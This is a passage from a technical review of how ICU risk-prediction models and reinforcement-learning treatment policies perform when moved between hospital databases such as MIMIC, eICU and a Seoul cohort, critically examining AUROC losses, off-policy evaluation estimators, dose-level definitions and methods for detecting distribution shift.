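| | MIMIC-III (training) | MIMIC-IV, 2013 onwards | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,762 | 21,682 | 43,878 |
| Median age | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| Women | 45% | 43% | 45% |
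| Died in hospital | 12.9% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| AUROC, latest values | – | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| AUROC, with trends | – | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| AUROC, with observation patterns | – | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The AUROC is 0.05 to 0.06 lower in eICU than in the later Boston patients, although age, sex and mortality are nearly the same, so differences in those averages explain almost none of the gap. The table doesn't include weight or a severity score, and some of the gap could arise because eICU patients are harder to rank by risk. The AUROC of a model trained in eICU on the same features would show whether they are, but Pike mainly reports how much each layer added in his local eICU models.

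Observation patterns account for a small part of the gap. Adding them raised the AUROC by about 0.005 in Boston and lowered it by 0.001 in eICU, which widened the gap by roughly 0.007 out of a total of 0.058. The gap was just as large for the model that used mostly the latest values. Measurement differences could still explain some of the remainder, because hospitals can also differ in how they take and define the values themselves. Pike left coma scores out of all the models because the databases code them differently, so they did not cause the loss in eICU. He also left ventilation out of the models he moved to eICU because he couldn't define a ventilation episode there in a comparable way, and this may have added a little to the loss.

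Pike also showed that the timing of measurements matters even when their number doesn't change. He deleted about three quarters of each eICU patient's measurements, either at random or so that the remaining ones were spread over the 48 hours. He scored the models by log loss, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. With full records, the model with trends and the one with observation patterns both had a log loss of about 0.295. Compared with random deletion, spreading the measurements lowered the log loss by 0.007 for the model with trends and by 0.043 for the one with observation patterns. The records of a hospital that checks lactate on a schedule would differ in this way from those of one that checks it when a patient looks worse. However, Pike's simulated deletions ignored how the patient was doing, which real staff consider when deciding what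 to measure.

The results differed in the opposite direction. When Pike trained on eICU, observation patterns improved predictions in Boston too, even after he cut the training data to 7,762 patients. Adding the MIMIC-IV patients to the MIMIC-III training data gave no clear benefit in eICU. He infers that the variety of measurement habits in the training data may matter more than the number of patients, but MIMIC and eICU differ in other ways whose effects he couldn't separate.

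### Small cohorts can go either way

Pike's loss of about 0.05 is based on more than 43,000 patients. Studies that moved models between the same two databases for narrower patient groups found much larger gains and losses.

Chen, Yuan and Ma (2026), in *Interpretable gradient boosting machine model for predicting in-hospital mortality*, built a model for sepsis patients who also had heart damage. It had an AUROC of 0.751 (95% confidence interval 0.614 to 0.867) in a held-out part of MIMIC-IV, 0.924 (0.891 to 0.952) among 721 eICU patients, and 0.703 (0.573 to 0.841) among 107 patients at a hospital in Xinjiang, China.

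The model was developed on MIMIC-IV, so the right comparison for its score of 0.703 in Xinjiang is its home score of 0.751. Comparing it with 0.924 would make the drop between America and China look much larger than 0.048. The Chinese cohort had only 23 deaths, and the confidence interval for Xinjiang includes the home score. The study therefore provides no clear evidence that the model performs worse in China, but it can't rule out a large loss either.

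The eICU result is strange. Chen and colleagues attribute it to eICU's more complete data and higher mortality, 25.5% against 13.1% in MIMIC-IV. But higher mortality alone doesn't raise the AUROC much. By the same formula as before, the spread of log-odds would have to be more than twice as wide in eICU as in MIMIC-IV (2.03 against 0.96) to explain the result. Patients selected by one definition are unlikely to differ that much between two sets of American hospitals. Data quality is also a doubtful explanation, because Rockenschaub and colleagues had to drop 80 eICU hospitals with no recorded sepsis.

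The model's score on its home data is questionable. The researchers say they held back 20% of 769 patients for testing, which would be about 154 patients with 20 deaths. But every accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in their results table fits a test set of 61 patients, of whom 22 died. Mortality in that test set would be 36%, almost three times that of the whole MIMIC-IV cohort.

Their baseline table also gives a median red blood cell count of 14.5. Healthy adults have about four to six trillion red cells per litre, so the number looks like the red cell distribution width, a percentage that is typically about 14. The red cell count was one of the model's eight most important features. If the Xinjiang records held true red cell counts, the model would have learned from values of about 14 and then received values of about 4. This labelling error would look like a difference between patients.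 The patients in Xinjiang and eICU also differed significantly from those in MIMIC-IV in body weight, but weight isn't one of the model's inputs, so it could have affected the predictions only indirectly, for example through the SOFA score.

A study in *BMC Cancer* found the opposite change between the same databases. According to the summary in *Colorectal Cancer ICU Risk Model Fails External Validation* (Yesil, 2026), a model that predicted death within 28 days among older patients with colorectal cancer had an AUROC of 0.825 in MIMIC-IV and 0.615 in eICU, where it also overestimated the risk. The eICU figure is very uncertain because the sample was small and included few patients with one of the two outcomes. From MIMIC-IV to eICU, one model's AUROC rose by 0.17 and the other's fell by 0.21. Changes this large in opposite directions probably come mostly from small samples and from how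 each team built its cohort, so we can learn little from them about the two databases.

### A recipe that moved without its model

Some studies that report an external validation never apply a finished model to another hospital's patients. For example, *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) used 15,589 stays at the University Hospital Münster to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, so that doctors can read the curves and delete implausible ones. The AUROC was 0.680 in Münster and 0.760 in MIMIC-IV.

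The researchers retrained the model on the MIMIC-IV data before testing it there, so the result shows that the features and the method also work in Boston, but not whether the risk curves learned in Münster would. A second method gave a similar difference, 0.665 in Münster and 0.772 in Boston.

This design does show that readmission is easier to predict in Boston than in Münster with nearly the same features. The difference may come from how patients were selected. Münster's cohort was 68% men, came from units run by the anaesthesiology department, and left out patients who went home or to another institution soon after intensive care, because the researchers couldn't see whether they were readmitted. The study doesn't test any of these explanations.

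### Models already running on wards

All the tests described so far used old records. In deployment, a model runs on records as staff enter them, with gaps and delays, and staff may respond to its alerts. There is less evidence from deployment, and most of it covers whole hospitals, not only their ICUs.

The best-known case is the sepsis model that Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, deployed across hundreds of hospitals. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that an external validation at a large academic centre found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. If seven in every 100 patients had sepsis, for example, the model would flag 18 patients, of whom only about two would have sepsis, so about eight in nine alerts would be false.

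A narrow mix of patients is unlikely to explain an AUROC as low as 0.63. If the median risk were 5%, a correct model would score 0.63 only if 95% of patients had predicted risks between about 2% and 12%. A large hospital treats everyone from healthy people having minor operations to patients in shock, so a useful sepsis model should spread its predictions far more widely. Either the model's inputs carried little information about sepsis at that hospital, or the model weighted them wrongly. Measuring a drop in performance would also require a home score based on the same definition of sepsis, so the 0.63 alone doesn't show one. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe only the original version.

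Patients can change while the hospital stays the same. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) recounts that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the alert rate of the same model, Epic's sepsis model, more than doubled at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had to shut the service down. The formula and the record software had not changed, but the wards had filled with patients who had fever and failing lungs.

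More alerts don't prove that the predictions were wrong, because a correct model would also raise more alerts if the new patients were more likely to develop sepsis. Judging whether the model had lost accuracy would require comparing its alerts with patients' outcomes. The hospital switched the model off because of the false alarms and the workload they caused, but a correct model with a fixed threshold can also overload staff.

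The same 2024 study trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on earlier years of data from each of two German hospitals, which contributed 189,775 and 180,976 cases. It then applied the models to later years at the same hospital, up to 2021, including part of the pandemic. This is an easier test than a move to another hospital, because each model had learned from that hospital's own patients and practices. The AUROC didn't change significantly from year to year for any model, and the number of alerts didn't surge. Calibration still shifted for sepsis and delirium, though not for kidney injury. The researchers found no change in net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alerts against false ones at a chosen threshold.

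A delirium model has been moved to another hospital while in live use. Delirium is sudden confusion, common in older inpatients and often missed. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* describes the model at its home hospital, in a study of 32,284 admissions. After deployment, staff detected delirium about four times as often among the patients they assessed, and patients received lower daily doses of sedatives and antipsychotic drugs.

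A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* then tested the model, without retraining it, at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside in New York. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.91 there and 0.94 at the original hospital. Patients at the second hospital were older (median age 75.8 versus 72.6) and differed in sex, race, diagnoses and the share with dementia. The study covered 33,095 admissions of patients aged 60 or over, none of them in intensive care.

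At the second hospital, 25.9% of the patients the model flagged had delirium, compared with 19.4% at the original hospital, even though the AUROC was lower. The share of correct alerts depends on how common the condition is as well as on the model. If the model had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate at both hospitals, the odds of delirium would have to be about 1.45 times as high at the second, which is plausible for older patients with a different rate of dementia. Anyone who looked only at the share of correct alerts would have concluded that the model worked better at the second hospital.

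Delirium detection at the second hospital rose from 9.2% to 19.6% a month after the model went live. A change in age can't explain the rise, because delirium becomes more common with age and the patients before deployment were older (a median age of 78.0). However, the two hospitals belong to one health system and probably share much of their software and note-taking practice. The model reads clinical notes, so a hospital with different forms or another language would be a much harder test.

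### How much of the loss comes from the patients

Studies that moved models between databases rarely separate the performance loss by cause, but together they limit how much some causes could explain. Differences in average age explain little of the loss. Average ages were almost identical across Rockenschaub and colleagues' four databases and across Pike's three cohorts, yet models lost between 0.03 and 0.21. Zhang and colleagues attributed 29.5% of the loss to age, but in a shift they had introduced deliberately. At Mount Sinai, where patients were three years older and differed in several other ways, the loss was 0.03.

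Sex is also a minor factor in these transfers, though it could matter more if the sex ratio were more skewed. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, an October 2026 review, describes a well-known kidney-injury model that was trained on data from United States veterans, 94% of them men.

Severity of illness is the patient characteristic most likely to explain a sizeable loss in performance, and it is also the hardest to separate from care. Amsterdam's stays were 72% surgical and eICU's were 79% medical, so the two databases differ at once in how ill patients are, why they were admitted and how doctors treat them. The models' inputs did not include diagnosis or treatment, so the Amsterdam kidney-injury model's loss of 0.15 or more from ill-fitting relations could include the effects of unrecorded differences between patients as well as differences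 in measurement.

None of these studies reports how a model's accuracy changes with body weight after a move. Most of the moves were between American hospitals or between America and Europe, where weights differ less than they do between Boston and Seoul. The nearest evidence from lighter populations is indirect. According to the kidney-injury review, a 20-variable model transferred moderately well to five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it locally. The improvement means that the model lost some accuracy because relations it had learned held less well in those hospitals, but it doesn't show whether weight, some other characteristic or local practice was responsible.

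## What happens when treatment policies move between hospitals

Researchers have tested several treatment policies on a second hospital's records, and most report that the policies still performed well. These reports are hard to interpret because researchers have to estimate from old records what a policy's recommendations would have achieved, and these estimates are least reliable in small cohorts like Seoul's.

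### Learning a policy from past decisions

Most of these policies come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of past decisions without trying out treatments. Lim and colleagues, whose sepsis policies are typical, divided each patient's record into four-hour windows, from 24 hours before the suspected start of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The state is the information recorded in one window, here 42 clinical variables and, in some versions, a summary of the clinical notes. The action is one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with five levels of each. The reward is 0 until the last window, where it is +1 if the patient survives for 90 days and −1 if the patient dies.

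A learning algorithm then estimates Q(s, a), the average reward that patients in state s can expect if they receive action a now and the best available treatment afterwards. It does this by working backwards from the outcome:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward in the current window, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor at or just below 1.

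Suppose that stable patients have a 90% chance of survival and patients in shock have a 50% chance. If the value of a state is the chance of survival minus the chance of death, being stable has a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and being in shock has a value of 0. Among patients with low blood pressure, 60% of those on a low dose were stable in the next window and the rest were in shock, so the low dose has a value of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. On a high dose, 75% were stable, so the high dose has a value of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The policy therefore recommends the high dose.

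Choosing the dose with the highest estimated value is unreliable when data are sparse. If only two patients in a given state received a particular dose and both happened to survive, that dose gets a value of 1 and the policy chooses it. Offline reinforcement learning methods therefore keep the policy close to what clinicians did. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions that clinicians chose reasonably often in similar states. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that are rare in the records and raises the values of those that clinicians took. Neither method corrects for unrecorded reasons why clinicians chose a dose.

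### Weighted importance sampling

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform from records of care that followed other decisions. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy would have. For each decision, an analyst divides the policy's probability of choosing the recorded action by the clinicians' probability of choosing it. Multiplying these ratios over all of a patient's decisions gives the patient's weight w, and the estimate is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards G:

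V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This multiplication can leave very few patients in the average. Lim and colleagues' episodes last up to 72 hours, or 18 decisions. If a policy always names a single action and clinicians choose that action 90% of the time, only 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, of patients would receive the policy's treatment throughout all 18 decisions. That is about 90 of Seoul's 599 patients. If clinicians agree with the policy half the time, the share falls to one patient in 262,144. Researchers often soften the policy by giving every action some probability. This keeps more patients in the average, but their weights can still be extremely unequal.

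The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. Analysts usually approximate it as 1/Σw², with weights that add up to 1. Volkers's *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation* gives an example from MIMIC-IV, for a policy that recommended a ventilator pressure setting. Two of the 1,457 test patients had weights of 0.46 and 0.25, or 71% of the total weight. The effective sample size was therefore at most 1/(0.46² + 0.25²), or 3.6 patients.

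Volkers trained 40 policies on different random splits of the data, and 47.5% of them showed no improvement over the clinicians. A researcher who reported only the best of the 40 would have claimed an improvement. When Volkers penalised policies for departing from clinicians' decisions, the effective sample size rose to as much as 40% of the test set, but no policy consistently outperformed the clinicians.

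A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate either. Volkers also trained policies to maximise the effective sample size. Nearly all the training patients then counted equally, but on new patients the effective sample size was only about 10% of the total. The policies had learned to offset a very low ratio at one decision with high ratios at later ones, so the products of the ratios looked reasonable even though the individual decisions differed from the clinicians'.

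In small cohorts, WIS also tends to drift towards the clinicians' own results. With a single patient, the weight is always 1, so the estimate is that patient's outcome, whatever the policy recommends. WIS also needs a model of how clinicians choose doses, which analysts have to refit at each hospital. In Volkers' data, such models predicted the clinicians' choice correctly about 61% of the time when given the previous ventilator setting, and about 30% without it. An analyst with 599 patients would struggle to fit a good model.

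### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the long products. It works backwards as in the learning step, but it replaces the best next action with the action the policy under test would choose. The estimate is the average value of the policy's first action across patients. Every patient contributes, so the estimate doesn't depend on a few heavily weighted patients.

If the policy picks a dose that no similar patient received, the fitted model, usually a neural network, has to extrapolate the value beyond its data. Any error then carries into the value of every earlier time window, and the result can fall outside the range of possible rewards.

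FQE can also give a policy a higher score for copying harmful patterns. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, compared two sepsis policies trained on MIMIC-III. One imitated clinicians and used their earlier doses as an input, while the other learned from rewards and used only the patient's condition. FQE scored the imitating policy higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. They then raised the lactate values in the records and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment as lactate rises, but the imitating policy cut treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate. The other policy increased it by about 10%.

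Ren and Liao attribute this to patients whose doctors had moved to comfort care. These patients often have very high lactate and falling doses, and the records don't label the change in goal. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers couldn't identify these patients. The audit also measures agreement with guidelines, not survival.

A doubly robust (DR) estimate combines the two approaches by correcting estimated values with importance weights, but it is still vulnerable to these problems. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. With a reward based on an early-warning score, the clinicians' recorded care was worth −4.39. WIS scored a policy that chose doses at random at −3.84, above the clinicians and three of the four reinforcement-learning methods. DR scored a policy that always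 gave the maximum dose of both treatments at −0.19, far above the clinicians. A hospital can't use an estimator that ranks maximum doses for everyone above real care to judge whether a policy is safe.

### Two gaps that change together

Papers on reinforcement learning often use "distributional shift" to mean the gap between what a policy recommends and what clinicians did. This gap exists even when a hospital tests a policy on its own patients, as in Volkers' study. Moving a policy to another hospital adds differences in the patients, in how they respond to a dose, and in how staff record care.

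Moving a policy also changes the gap between its recommended doses and the doses clinicians give, because clinicians at the new hospital have their own habits. If they dose more like the policy, weighted importance sampling (WIS) draws on more patients and gives a more precise estimate, even though the policy's recommendations are no better. A lower score after a move can therefore mean worse recommendations, patients who are more likely to die under any treatment, or a noisier estimate.

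The value the clinicians themselves achieved is a useful reference. With rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death and no discounting, it equals the survival rate minus the mortality rate. Based on the 90-day mortality in Lim and colleagues' baseline table, it is 0.56 in MIMIC-III, 0.48 in MIMIC-IV and 0.52 in Seoul.

The outcome definition also changes the clinicians' value that a policy is compared with. Gao reports a weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimate of 0.92 for a MIMIC-III sepsis policy, against about 0.70 for Lim and colleagues' policy on the same database. But Gao counted only deaths within 48 hours of a patient's last observation, which gives a mortality of 9.2% and a clinicians' value of 0.82. The apparent gain over clinicians is therefore 0.10 for Gao's policy, smaller than the 0.14 for Lim and colleagues' policy.

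### The Seoul results

Lim and colleagues trained policies on each of their three cohorts and tested them on the others. They used the version trained with CQL on both clinical variables and notes. The table also includes the locally trained policies for comparison. OPERA combines several estimators into one weighted score.

| Tested on | Trained on | OPERA | FQE | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Seoul | 2.93 | 1.68 | 0.729 |
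| Seoul | MIMIC-III | 2.01 | 0.84 | 0.731 |
| Seoul | MIMIC-IV | 2.91 | 0.90 | 0.744 |
| MIMIC-III | MIMIC-III | 3.33 | 1.35 | 0.702 |
| MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | 3.97 | 1.49 | 0.649 |
| MIMIC-III | Seoul | 2.83 | 1.15 | 0.601 |
| MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV | 3.88 | 7.52 | 0.758 |
| MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-III | 3.00 | 2.12 | 0.689 |
| MIMIC-IV | Seoul | 3.11 | 1.19 | 0.677 |

The OPERA column suggests that the MIMIC-III policy does badly in Seoul and that the MIMIC-IV policy does as well as a local one. In the WIS column, the three policies differ by at most 0.015, while the standard deviation across training runs is 0.04 to 0.065. Even if all 599 patients counted equally, the standard error from sampling patients alone would be about 0.03. The effective sample size, which the paper doesn't report, must be smaller than 599, so the real error is larger.

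The WIS values are also suspiciously high. A value of 0.73 means that at least 86% of patients would survive, so mortality in Seoul would fall from 24% to about 13%. Better dosing of two standard treatments is unlikely to prevent almost half of the deaths. More likely, the patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations were less ill.

In Boston, WIS estimates are 0.05 to 0.10 higher for the local policies than for the imported ones. The local policy has no such advantage in Seoul, perhaps because it was trained on only a few hundred patients. On MIMIC-III, however, the OPERA estimate is higher for the policy imported from MIMIC-IV (3.97) than for the local one (3.33). MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV share some patients, so that comparison doesn't test the imported policy only on new patients.

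### Scores that no policy could earn

With the reward that Lim and colleagues describe, the best possible result for any patient is +1 at the end, so a policy's average result can't exceed 1. Yet every OPERA score in the table is above 2, and one FQE score is 7.52.

The paper does not mention rescaling the rewards, and the WIS scores are evidence against a rescaling applied to all the estimators. WIS is a weighted average of rewards that patients received, so it stays within their range, and all the WIS scores in the paper lie between 0.37 and 0.79. The researchers may have used a different scale for the other estimators without mentioning it. If they did not, the high scores are overestimates produced by the fitted value functions. Either way, a reader cannot convert an OPERA score of 2.9 into a survival rate.

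Small errors would be enough to produce a score far above 1. If the value function is too high by 0.1 at each step from one window to the next, the error after 18 windows is 1.8. The paper treats the differences between successive value estimates as a sign of low overestimation because they cluster around zero for the policies that use both kinds of data. But if that cluster is centred slightly above zero, the errors could still add up to a score that high.

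CQL may contribute to the scores above 1, since it raises the values of actions that clinicians took. It can't be the whole explanation, because a BCQ policy also scored above 2 after the researchers added a module that links notes to clinical variables. These scores also affect the paper's main claim, that notes improve treatment policies, because the evidence for it rests largely on OPERA, DR and FQE. On WIS, all three combined policies scored slightly lower than the notes-only policies in MIMIC-III.

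The difference between 2.01 and 2.91 is several times the variation across training runs, so the MIMIC-III policy's value estimates do behave differently on Seoul patients. The scores can't show whether its recommendations are worse.

### What the researchers think went wrong

Lim and colleagues attribute the better transfer from MIMIC-IV to its data quality, more consistent notes and a more uniform approach to sepsis after guidelines changed. They didn't test any of these explanations or isolate the effects of age, weight, severity or sex, so the results don't show how much the patient mix matters.

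Clinical notes make the comparison harder still. Lim and colleagues say their notes mix English medical jargon with other languages, and they used a large language model to summarise them. When a policy is moved from Boston to Seoul, the notes therefore differ as well as the patients. Testing the policies that use only clinical variables would remove this problem.

A test within Boston could help separate the effect of the patient mix from other causes. The researchers could select MIMIC-IV patients who resemble Seoul's in age, weight, severity and sex, and evaluate a Boston policy on them. If its advantage over the clinicians shrank as much as it does in Seoul, the patient mix would be a likely cause. If the advantage didn't change, differences in notes, recording or care would be more likely causes. The test would need an estimator that gives possible values, and enough low-weight patients,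 who are scarce in Boston.

### One dose label, two doses

A policy with 25 actions recommends dose levels rather than exact doses, so researchers have to decide which doses belong to each level. They often set the limits by percentiles, so that the patients who received any fluid are spread across the four upper levels. Gao's percentile limits for MIMIC-III are 50, 180 and 530 for fluid, presumably in millilitres per four hours, and 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45 µg/kg/min for vasopressors.

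If a second hospital sets its own percentile limits, the same label can stand for a different dose. The last column below shows a hypothetical hospital where every patient gets 30% less fluid than in Boston.

| Fluid level | MIMIC-III limits | Hospital with 30% lower doses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | up to 50 | up to 35 |
| 2 | 50 to 180 | 35 to 126 |
| 3 | 180 to 530 | 126 to 371 |
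| 4 | over 530 | over 371 |

An order of 450 mL is level 3 in Boston and level 4 at the second hospital. If the Boston policy recommends level 4, which meant more than 530 mL in its training data, an evaluator who compares only labels will count that patient as having received the recommended treatment. Staff who convert the label to a dose with the second hospital's table will also give a smaller dose than level 4 meant in training.

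With local percentiles, the labels still agree when two hospitals record the same norepinephrine treatment in units that differ by a constant factor, as with the salt and the base form. This is an advantage, and it holds because the limits scale by the same factor. But the labels would also agree if one hospital really gave doses that were higher by a constant factor, so they can't be used to tell a difference in units from a difference in dose.

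If every hospital used Boston's limits, each label would mean the same range of doses everywhere, though the dose per kilogram would still differ between heavier and lighter patients. But a hospital that gives less fluid would then have few patients at level 4, so fewer of its patients would match a policy that recommends that level, and the effective sample size would shrink. Level 4 also has no upper limit, so 600 mL and 2,000 mL count as the same action under either rule.

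Lim and colleagues don't say whether they set the limits separately for each hospital. That choice could affect their cross-hospital scores and the doses a Seoul patient would receive. Researchers who move a policy should publish the limits they used at each hospital and report, in real units, how far its recommendations differ from local practice.

### Agreement with doctors in a second database

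The best-known sepsis treatment policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in 2018. They trained it on MIMIC-III, then compared its recommendations with the doses that doctors gave in about 79,000 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the recommended ones.

Higher survival among patients whose doctors' doses matched a policy is weaker evidence for the policy than it seems, because how closely the doses match depends on how ill the patient is. Suppose a hospital has 100 mild patients who get no vasopressor, of whom 95 survive, and 100 severe patients who get vasopressors at many different doses, of whom 60 survive. A policy that never recommends vasopressors matches the treatment of all the mild patients and none of the severe ones. Survival would be 95% where treatment matched the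 policy and 60% where it didn't, although following the policy could kill patients in shock.

Lim and colleagues use a similar measure. In Seoul, survival was 92% among the fifth of episodes in which treatment was closest to the locally trained policy's recommendations, and 61% among the fifth in which it was furthest away. The gap could come from good recommendations, differences in severity or both. Comparing patients with similar severity would reduce the influence of severity, but Lim and colleagues' coma scores show how hard it is to measure severity the same way in two places.

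Roggeveen and colleagues (2021) trained a sepsis treatment policy on MIMIC patients and tested it on the Amsterdam database. Off-policy evaluation favoured the policy over the doctors in both databases, despite marked differences in patients and treatment habits, but both estimates have the weaknesses described above. More than two thirds of Amsterdam patients received vasopressors, so a policy that favours these drugs could look closer to local practice there than in many American units.

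Moving a treatment policy between departments can be as hard as moving it between countries. Nauka and colleagues (2025) examined whether sepsis policies transfer to emergency care, and Ren and Liao cite their paper as evidence that policies trained in intensive care run into difficulties in new settings. Emergency patients are at an earlier stage of treatment and often have fewer test results, so a policy trained in intensive care has to recommend doses for patient states that were rare in its training data.

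Ren and Liao applied their two policies to MIMIC-IV without retraining. In one test they altered the records to show either lower blood pressure alone or lower blood pressure with a faster heart rate and higher lactate. The imitating policy recommended less vasopressor for patients with all three signs of shock than for those with low pressure alone. On MIMIC-III it had treated the two situations almost identically, so its behaviour got worse on the newer data. The other policy increased the dose more for the sicker patients in both databases.

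The researchers also say that the imitating policy became more sensitive to irrelevant changes in creatinine, but their averages over five training runs don't support this. Its sensitivity was 0.060 on MIMIC-III and 0.062 on MIMIC-IV, and the gap between the policies widened because the other policy became less sensitive. Both databases come from the same Boston hospital, so the test covers a change of period and recording system, not a change of hospital.

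### Electrolytes from Pennsylvania to Boston

*Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* (Prasad, Mandyam and colleagues, 2022) presents a policy for replacing potassium, magnesium and phosphate, built using data from 13,234 visits to three University of Pennsylvania hospitals between 2010 and 2015. Every six hours, the policy determines whether to give a supplement, how much to give, and whether to give it by mouth or by drip. The reward penalises levels outside the normal range and the cost of each dose.

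In the Pennsylvania records, 73% of potassium and 88% of magnesium replacements took place when the level was already normal or high. The learned policy recommended about 62% fewer potassium and 64% fewer magnesium replacements than doctors had ordered. On MIMIC-IV, it again recommended fewer replacements than doctors had ordered, and more of them by mouth. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the policy performs similarly in both hospital systems.

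Prasad and colleagues showed that their policy makes similar recommendations at a new hospital. Their MIMIC-IV test compares how often and by what route the policy would replace electrolytes, but it doesn't measure patients' potassium or heart rhythm afterwards. They also link the gap in Boston to Pennsylvania's doctors having replaced electrolytes less often. A policy can reproduce the habits of the hospital where it was developed, and replacing electrolytes less often at a new hospital could be an improvement or a poor fit for the patients there.

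The paper leaves some doubt about whether the policy itself was transferred. According to the results section, the researchers applied the Pennsylvania policy in Boston, but the methods section also describes training on 32,000 MIMIC-IV visits with 63 patient variables instead of 52. The paper reports identical sample counts for the two datasets (54,228 for potassium, for example), almost certainly because one set was copied by mistake.

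Electrolyte policies are nevertheless better suited to transfer than sepsis policies. Their reward depends mostly on a blood level that staff measure again within hours, so a hospital can quickly check part of the basis for the policy. With sepsis, the reward comes up to 90 days later, after hundreds of other decisions.

### A ventilator policy that failed on other hospitals' data

In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo (2026) tested policies in a simulator instead of using off-policy evaluation. They built the simulator from 70% of their 10,633 MIMIC-IV stays. For each simulated patient, it finds 100 similar patient-hours, keeps those with the same ventilator settings, and uses what happened next to simulate the patient's response. They then trained seven algorithms on the other 30% of the MIMIC-IV stays, and again on 3,877 eICU stays.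 They tested all the resulting policies on simulated Boston patients, so the policies trained on eICU were tested on patients from a different hospital.

The table shows results for 100 starting states of severely ill patients. The target is to meet the criteria for removing the breathing tube. An anomalous action is one that no doctor took for any of the similar patients.

| Policy | Training data | Met the criteria | Anomalous actions |
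|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated doctors | MIMIC-IV | 39% | 2% |
| Simulated doctors | eICU | 37% | 3% |
| Soft actor-critic | MIMIC-IV | 94% | 6% |
| Soft actor-critic | eICU | 7% | 69% |
| The other six algorithms | MIMIC-IV | 92–95% | 5–8% |
| The other six algorithms | eICU | 92–94% | 6–8% |

Performance barely changed for six of the algorithms but collapsed for the seventh. A shortage of training data can't explain the collapse, because the eICU set was slightly larger than the MIMIC-IV training set of about 3,200 stays. Chang and Kuo measured the largest gap between the two databases' cumulative distributions, which was 0.035 for heart rate and 0.061 for blood oxygen, but 0.161 for the breathing rate set on the ventilator. Doctors' settings therefore differed more than patients' vital signs, and a policy that learned from unfamiliar settings is more likely to choose actions missing from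 the simulator's training data. The results tables don't show the spread across training runs, so the collapse could also come from one unlucky run.

The other six results don't prove that those policies are safe to move between hospitals. The simulator includes only heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, age, sex and two ventilator settings, and it contains no eICU patients. One criterion for removing the tube is adequate blood oxygen on a low oxygen setting, which the policy controls. A 95% success rate, compared with 39% for simulated doctors, probably reflects the simulator and the criteria more than the quality of care. The benchmark is most useful as a warning, because an algorithm that performed as well as the others with local training data failed almost completely when its training data came from elsewhere.

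### Before a policy reaches patients

These transfer results come from old records or from a simulator built on them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reviews tools for SEP-1, an American quality measure for early sepsis care. It warns that such treatment policies may not generalise across settings or as practice changes, and recommends prospective tests with safety-focused endpoints before clinicians use them to guide fluids and vasopressors.

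A hospital can start by running a policy silently, generating recommendations for current patients that the treating staff don't see. Clinicians can then check the recommendations for dangerous doses, particularly in groups that were rare in the training data, such as very light patients. A silent run would also reveal missing inputs and wrong units. It can't show whether patients would do better under the policy, because staff still choose treatments without it. That would take a trial in which clinicians see the recommendations for only some patients.

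## Detecting a shift that matters

Before clinicians use a model, a hospital can compare its patients' features with those of the source population. It can also run the model silently, without showing clinicians the output, and compare the predictions for the two populations. Outcomes take longer to compare, because 90-day mortality takes three months to observe and a small unit needs years to collect enough deaths. Most methods for detecting shift therefore use only features and predictions, and they miss some of the most harmful shifts.

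### One feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares how a single feature is distributed in two groups. To test body weight, an analyst calculates, for every possible weight x, the share of each group that weighs x or less. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁ and F₂ are the shares in the two groups. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

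If weights in MIMIC-III and Seoul follow bell curves, their cumulative distributions differ most at 73 kg. About 88% of Seoul patients weigh less than that, compared with 34% of MIMIC-III patients, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is 0.54. The difference is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the group sizes. For groups of 599 and 11,114 patients, this threshold is 0.057.

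An analyst who tests 42 features separately at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms even if the hospitals are identical. Testing features separately can also miss differences in how they combine. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, half the patients are old and half are young, and half are light and half are heavy. At the first hospital, all the old patients are light and all the young ones are heavy, while at the second the reverse is true. D is 0 for both age and weight, although the hospitals share no combination of the two.

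### All features together

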